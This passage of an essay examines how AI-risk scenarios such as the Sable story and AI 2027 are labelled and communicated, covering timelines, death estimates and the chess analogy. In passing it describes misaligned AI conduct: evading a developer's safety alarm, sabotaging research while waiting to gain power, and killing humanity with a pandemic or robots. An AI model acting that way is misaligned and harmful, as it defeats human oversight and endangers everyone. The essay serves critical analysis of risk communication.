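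That is weaker than the online explanation. Readers can tell from the word "one" that other scenarios exist, but not that the writers adjusted this one to make it easier to believe. All the reasons quoted above come from the website, which many readers will never visit. The most useful sentence to print on the first page of such a story would be something like "We think the real thing could easily be faster than this and will certainly be stranger." Yudkowsky and Soares also write online that the arguments in the first part of the book "ultimately carry the case". A reader who has decided that Sable is silly needs to know that before closing the book.

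### The video retelling

The video series AI in Context, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, retold the Sable scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a 40-minute video that also had to cover the book's main arguments. Its makers then published a list of eight changes they had made to the scenario. For each change, they quote the book with page numbers and say whether they made it for simplicity, similarity to current AI systems, or both.

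In the video, Sable thinks in words instead of strings of numbers. It runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, and it retrains itself directly instead of subtly influencing how Galvanic trains it. The makers say these changes aren't a criticism of the book. They wanted to show that more capable versions of today's technology might be dangerous enough without a big design breakthrough.

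That is a stronger claim than the book's story needs, so it needs more support. In the book, Sable gets past Galvanic's safeguards partly because its thoughts change into a form the alarm can't detect. If Sable thinks in words, Galvanic's researchers could in principle read them, and the storyteller needs another reason why nobody notices. Changing a detail to make an AI more familiar can leave a gap in the argument, just as swapping nanotechnology for a pandemic can.

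The list labels its scenario better than anything Yudkowsky and Soares or the *AI 2027* group did, because a viewer can compare each change with the original and see why it was made. But it barely covers how people die, mentioning only that the book's pandemic comes in several waves. Anyone who only watches the video, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, will miss the list. The video's page links to it, along with several critiques of the book and a group of sources under the heading "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?"

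### AI 2027: the date and the deaths

Kokotajlo and his colleagues made a bolder claim for their scenario, calling it their "best guess" in the foreword to *AI 2027*. They say their goal is predictive accuracy, though they also call the scenario "one of many possible futures". Eli Lifland, one of the group, explained on AXRP (episode 50, 2026), a podcast about AI safety research, that they wrote what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved. They then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. For instance, they gave their AI one particular set of goals, which Lifland recalls thinking had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right.

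They couldn't just write down the likeliest event at every step, because that produces an unrealistically dull future. Lifland's example is a 3 per cent chance each month that something really wild happens. In any given month the safe prediction is that it won't. Over three years, though, the chance of at least one such event is:

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67

A story made entirely of likely months would contain no wild events, even though the odds are two to one that at least one will happen. Lifland thinks the group probably should have included more wild events, but critics could then pick out any one and correctly say that it almost certainly won't happen.

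The date caused the most trouble. When the group started writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2027. By the time they published in April 2025, his 50 per cent date had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027, which they still thought was the most likely single year, partly because changing the story's date would have been a lot of work.

The most likely year for AGI to arrive can easily come well before the median year. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AGI arrives in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029, and 48 per cent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 75 per cent chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of it. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 per cent.

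Few readers of a work called *AI 2027* will make that distinction. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the group added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was 2035, and several newspapers reported that the experts had postponed the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project, the group's organisation, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared an old most likely year with a new median. It conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. The subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", is more honest than the website's title but less memorable.

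The forecasts then moved back close to the date in the scenario's title. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow things down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The newspapers were still wrong about what the group had thought in 2025.

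A more serious mismatch concerns the deaths. In the ending the group found more plausible, a bioweapon kills nearly everyone. Lifland told AXRP that the group had "specifically posited" this weapon, and he thinks misaligned AIs in that position would have complete control whatever weapon they used. But he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 per cent, and says many of the group were close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario. He thinks such an AI might care slightly about people, and that keeping them alive would take very few of its resources.

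Even if everything up to 2030 had gone as they described, several of them thought the mass killing had about a 50 per cent chance of happening. Readers who know that the scenario is a "best guess" will assume that the group expected everybody to die. Losing control of the future would be a catastrophe even without the killing, and it might justify the same policies. But people remember the deaths, so the best place for the 50 per cent figure is right beside the description of them.

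The group also made the killing neater than they expected it to be in reality. When Buterin criticized the bioweapon, Kokotajlo replied that whatever really happens will probably be "a lot less... clean", perhaps more like a messy war. He said they had been under pressure to keep the scenario simple and short. That is a good reason, and readers would take the disease less literally if they knew about it.

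### Choosing a form

A single labelled story is the easiest kind of example to read to the end, and Lifland thinks it makes the danger feel more real than an abstract argument. If the story includes dates, readers can also check it against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was progressing at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 per cent. Their grades cover the speed of progress, but nobody can check the part about the bioweapon in advance.

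Writing a scenario can also teach the writers something. When the *AI 2027* group tried to work out what a misaligned AI would do after escaping from the company that built it, as many people imagine it would, they realised that it would probably fall behind the AIs that stayed, because the leading companies would still own most of the world's AI chips. The AI in their scenario therefore stays at the company, sabotages its research and waits for people to put it in charge.

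The most common failure is that readers remember the story but forget what kind of scenario it is. Stories also go out of date and can be hard to fix. The group gave one company a clear lead because that seemed right in early 2024. By publication the race looked closer, but they kept the lead because changing it would have affected everything else. Listing the main assumptions at the start helps with this. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), lists slow adoption by businesses and a shortage of investment as assumptions before one of its timelines begins, so readers know which story to discard if investment continues.

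Several stories can show that an outcome doesn't depend on one route. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred would have been more convincing than one, but that they lacked the time and space. *AI 2027* has two endings, partly because the group behind it worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were. They tried for a while to write a hopeful ending in which humanity had plenty of time to solve alignment, but couldn't come up with anything that seemed realistic. In the published version, people slow down by only a few months and get lucky, and the group had to add a warning that this was not a recommendation.

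When a warning includes several stories, readers may take the number of stories as a sign of how often things would go wrong. A hundred disaster stories by people who expect disaster are poor evidence of that, because they show only how many routes to disaster those people can imagine. Stories by people who disagree are more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write their own, and Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a few pages running to about 2035, predicting that he would hit problems along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares report that optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. They may be right, but they are judging those stories by the same arguments the stories are supposed to test. Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternatives to *AI 2027* anybody wrote.

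A sceptical reader has the least to accept when a scenario is a lower bound, provided the writer explains why it is one. A box about persuasion in *AI 2027* is a good example. The group considered having a superintelligence talk anyone into anything, but they knew that such claims make readers sceptical, and they weren't sure it was possible. So the AI in their scenario uses only office politics and lobbying. They say the plot would still work if the AI were only as good at these as a typical corporate lobbyist, and that they expect it to be much better. In *AGI Ruin*, by contrast, the lower-bound label is easy to miss.

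People who notice the label may still prepare only for the minimum. If they are told that the AI would be at least as good as a lobbyist, they may propose stricter rules on lobbying. The writer can say in advance that a defense against the minimum wouldn't be enough, which is true of any lower bound but easy to forget when the minimum is the only case described.

Finally, a writer can leave the mechanism out and rely on Yudkowsky's comparison with a top chess program, which he expects to beat him by moves he can't predict. Anyone who could reliably predict its moves could play as well as it does. Chess ratings put his confidence into numbers. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

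1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a gap of 800 points, this comes to about 0.99, and the formula doesn't include any moves. The argument properly answers a listener who says, "If you can't tell me how it would win, you have no reason to think it would."

But chess ratings come from thousands of games that people have played, and nobody has a rating for a superintelligence playing against humanity. The two sides also wouldn't start level, because people begin with the power stations, the factories and the armies. If a chess program has to play without its queen and both rooks, its rating no longer predicts the result, and a fairly ordinary player may beat it. The chess argument shows that somebody can sensibly predict a defeat without predicting the moves, but not that a superintelligence's advantage in thinking would outweigh its disadvantage in everything else. A listener who doubts that will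 want to hear how a superintelligence could overcome people's control of things like power stations.

The *AI 2027* group also used the chess comparison once their AIs surpassed the best humans, but they kept describing what the AIs did. They thought the project would lose much of its value if they just wrote that the AI would find a way to win. Vagueness is also hard to argue with. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses so much metaphor that it is hard to tell which premises to answer. A writer who leaves out the mechanism should therefore be especially clear about how big an advantage the AI has and what the evidence for it is, because that premise replaces the mechanism.

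### A worked rewrite

Here is the sort of paragraph that an advocate might put in an article for the general public:

> A misaligned superintelligence could kill us all with a pandemic. It designs a disease that spreads for weeks before anybody feels ill. By the time hospitals notice, almost everyone has it, and civilisation is over within days. That is why we have to stop companies from building superintelligence.

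Suppose its author is the advocate from earlier who gives nanotechnology a 60 per cent chance of being the means, disease 10 per cent, and something she can't name 30 per cent. She is 90 per cent sure that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, but would drop to 50 per cent if nanotechnology turned out to be impossible. Readers of her paragraph will think that she expects a pandemic. They may also wonder who runs the power stations afterwards. She could write this instead:

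> If somebody builds a superintelligence that doesn't want what we want, I think it will probably kill everyone. I don't know how. My best guess is molecular nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that can build copies of themselves, but you may well think that's impossible, so here is a story without it. People build robots that can run mines, power stations and chip factories, and the AI waits until the robots can manage without us. Then it releases a disease, and the robots find and kill the survivors. I chose a disease because you already know that diseases can kill millions of people, not because it's what I most expect. If nanotechnology is impossible, I'd put the chance that we all die at about even. If you then convinced me that no disease could do it, I'd only go down to perhaps 40 per cent, because the AI might find something that neither of us has thought of. Better vaccines alone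 wouldn't reassure me much, but I'd change my mind about most of this if you convinced me that the AI couldn't prepare any attack without somebody noticing and stopping it.

The 40 per cent follows roughly from her other numbers. With nanotechnology ruled out, the ratio of disease to "something else" is one to three, so disease accounts for about a quarter of her remaining 50 per cent. Ruling out disease too would lower her estimate to 37.5 per cent if an AI that had planned to use a disease then gave up. It would sometimes find another way, so her estimate is a little higher. An advocate who has never put numbers on these risks shouldn't invent them. They can say "I'd be somewhat less worried, but still worried" if that's true.

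The new version passes the test of whether the argument would survive if readers knew how she chose the example, because she has told them. It is also more than three times as long and has lost most of its drama, so an editor will want to cut it. The editor can remove the percentages but should keep the robots, since the argument doesn't work without them, and the sentence admitting that she expects something else.

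On the radio, she may have ten seconds. She could say, "It might use a disease once robots can keep the power on. I'd bet on something stranger, and ruling out disease wouldn't make me feel safe."
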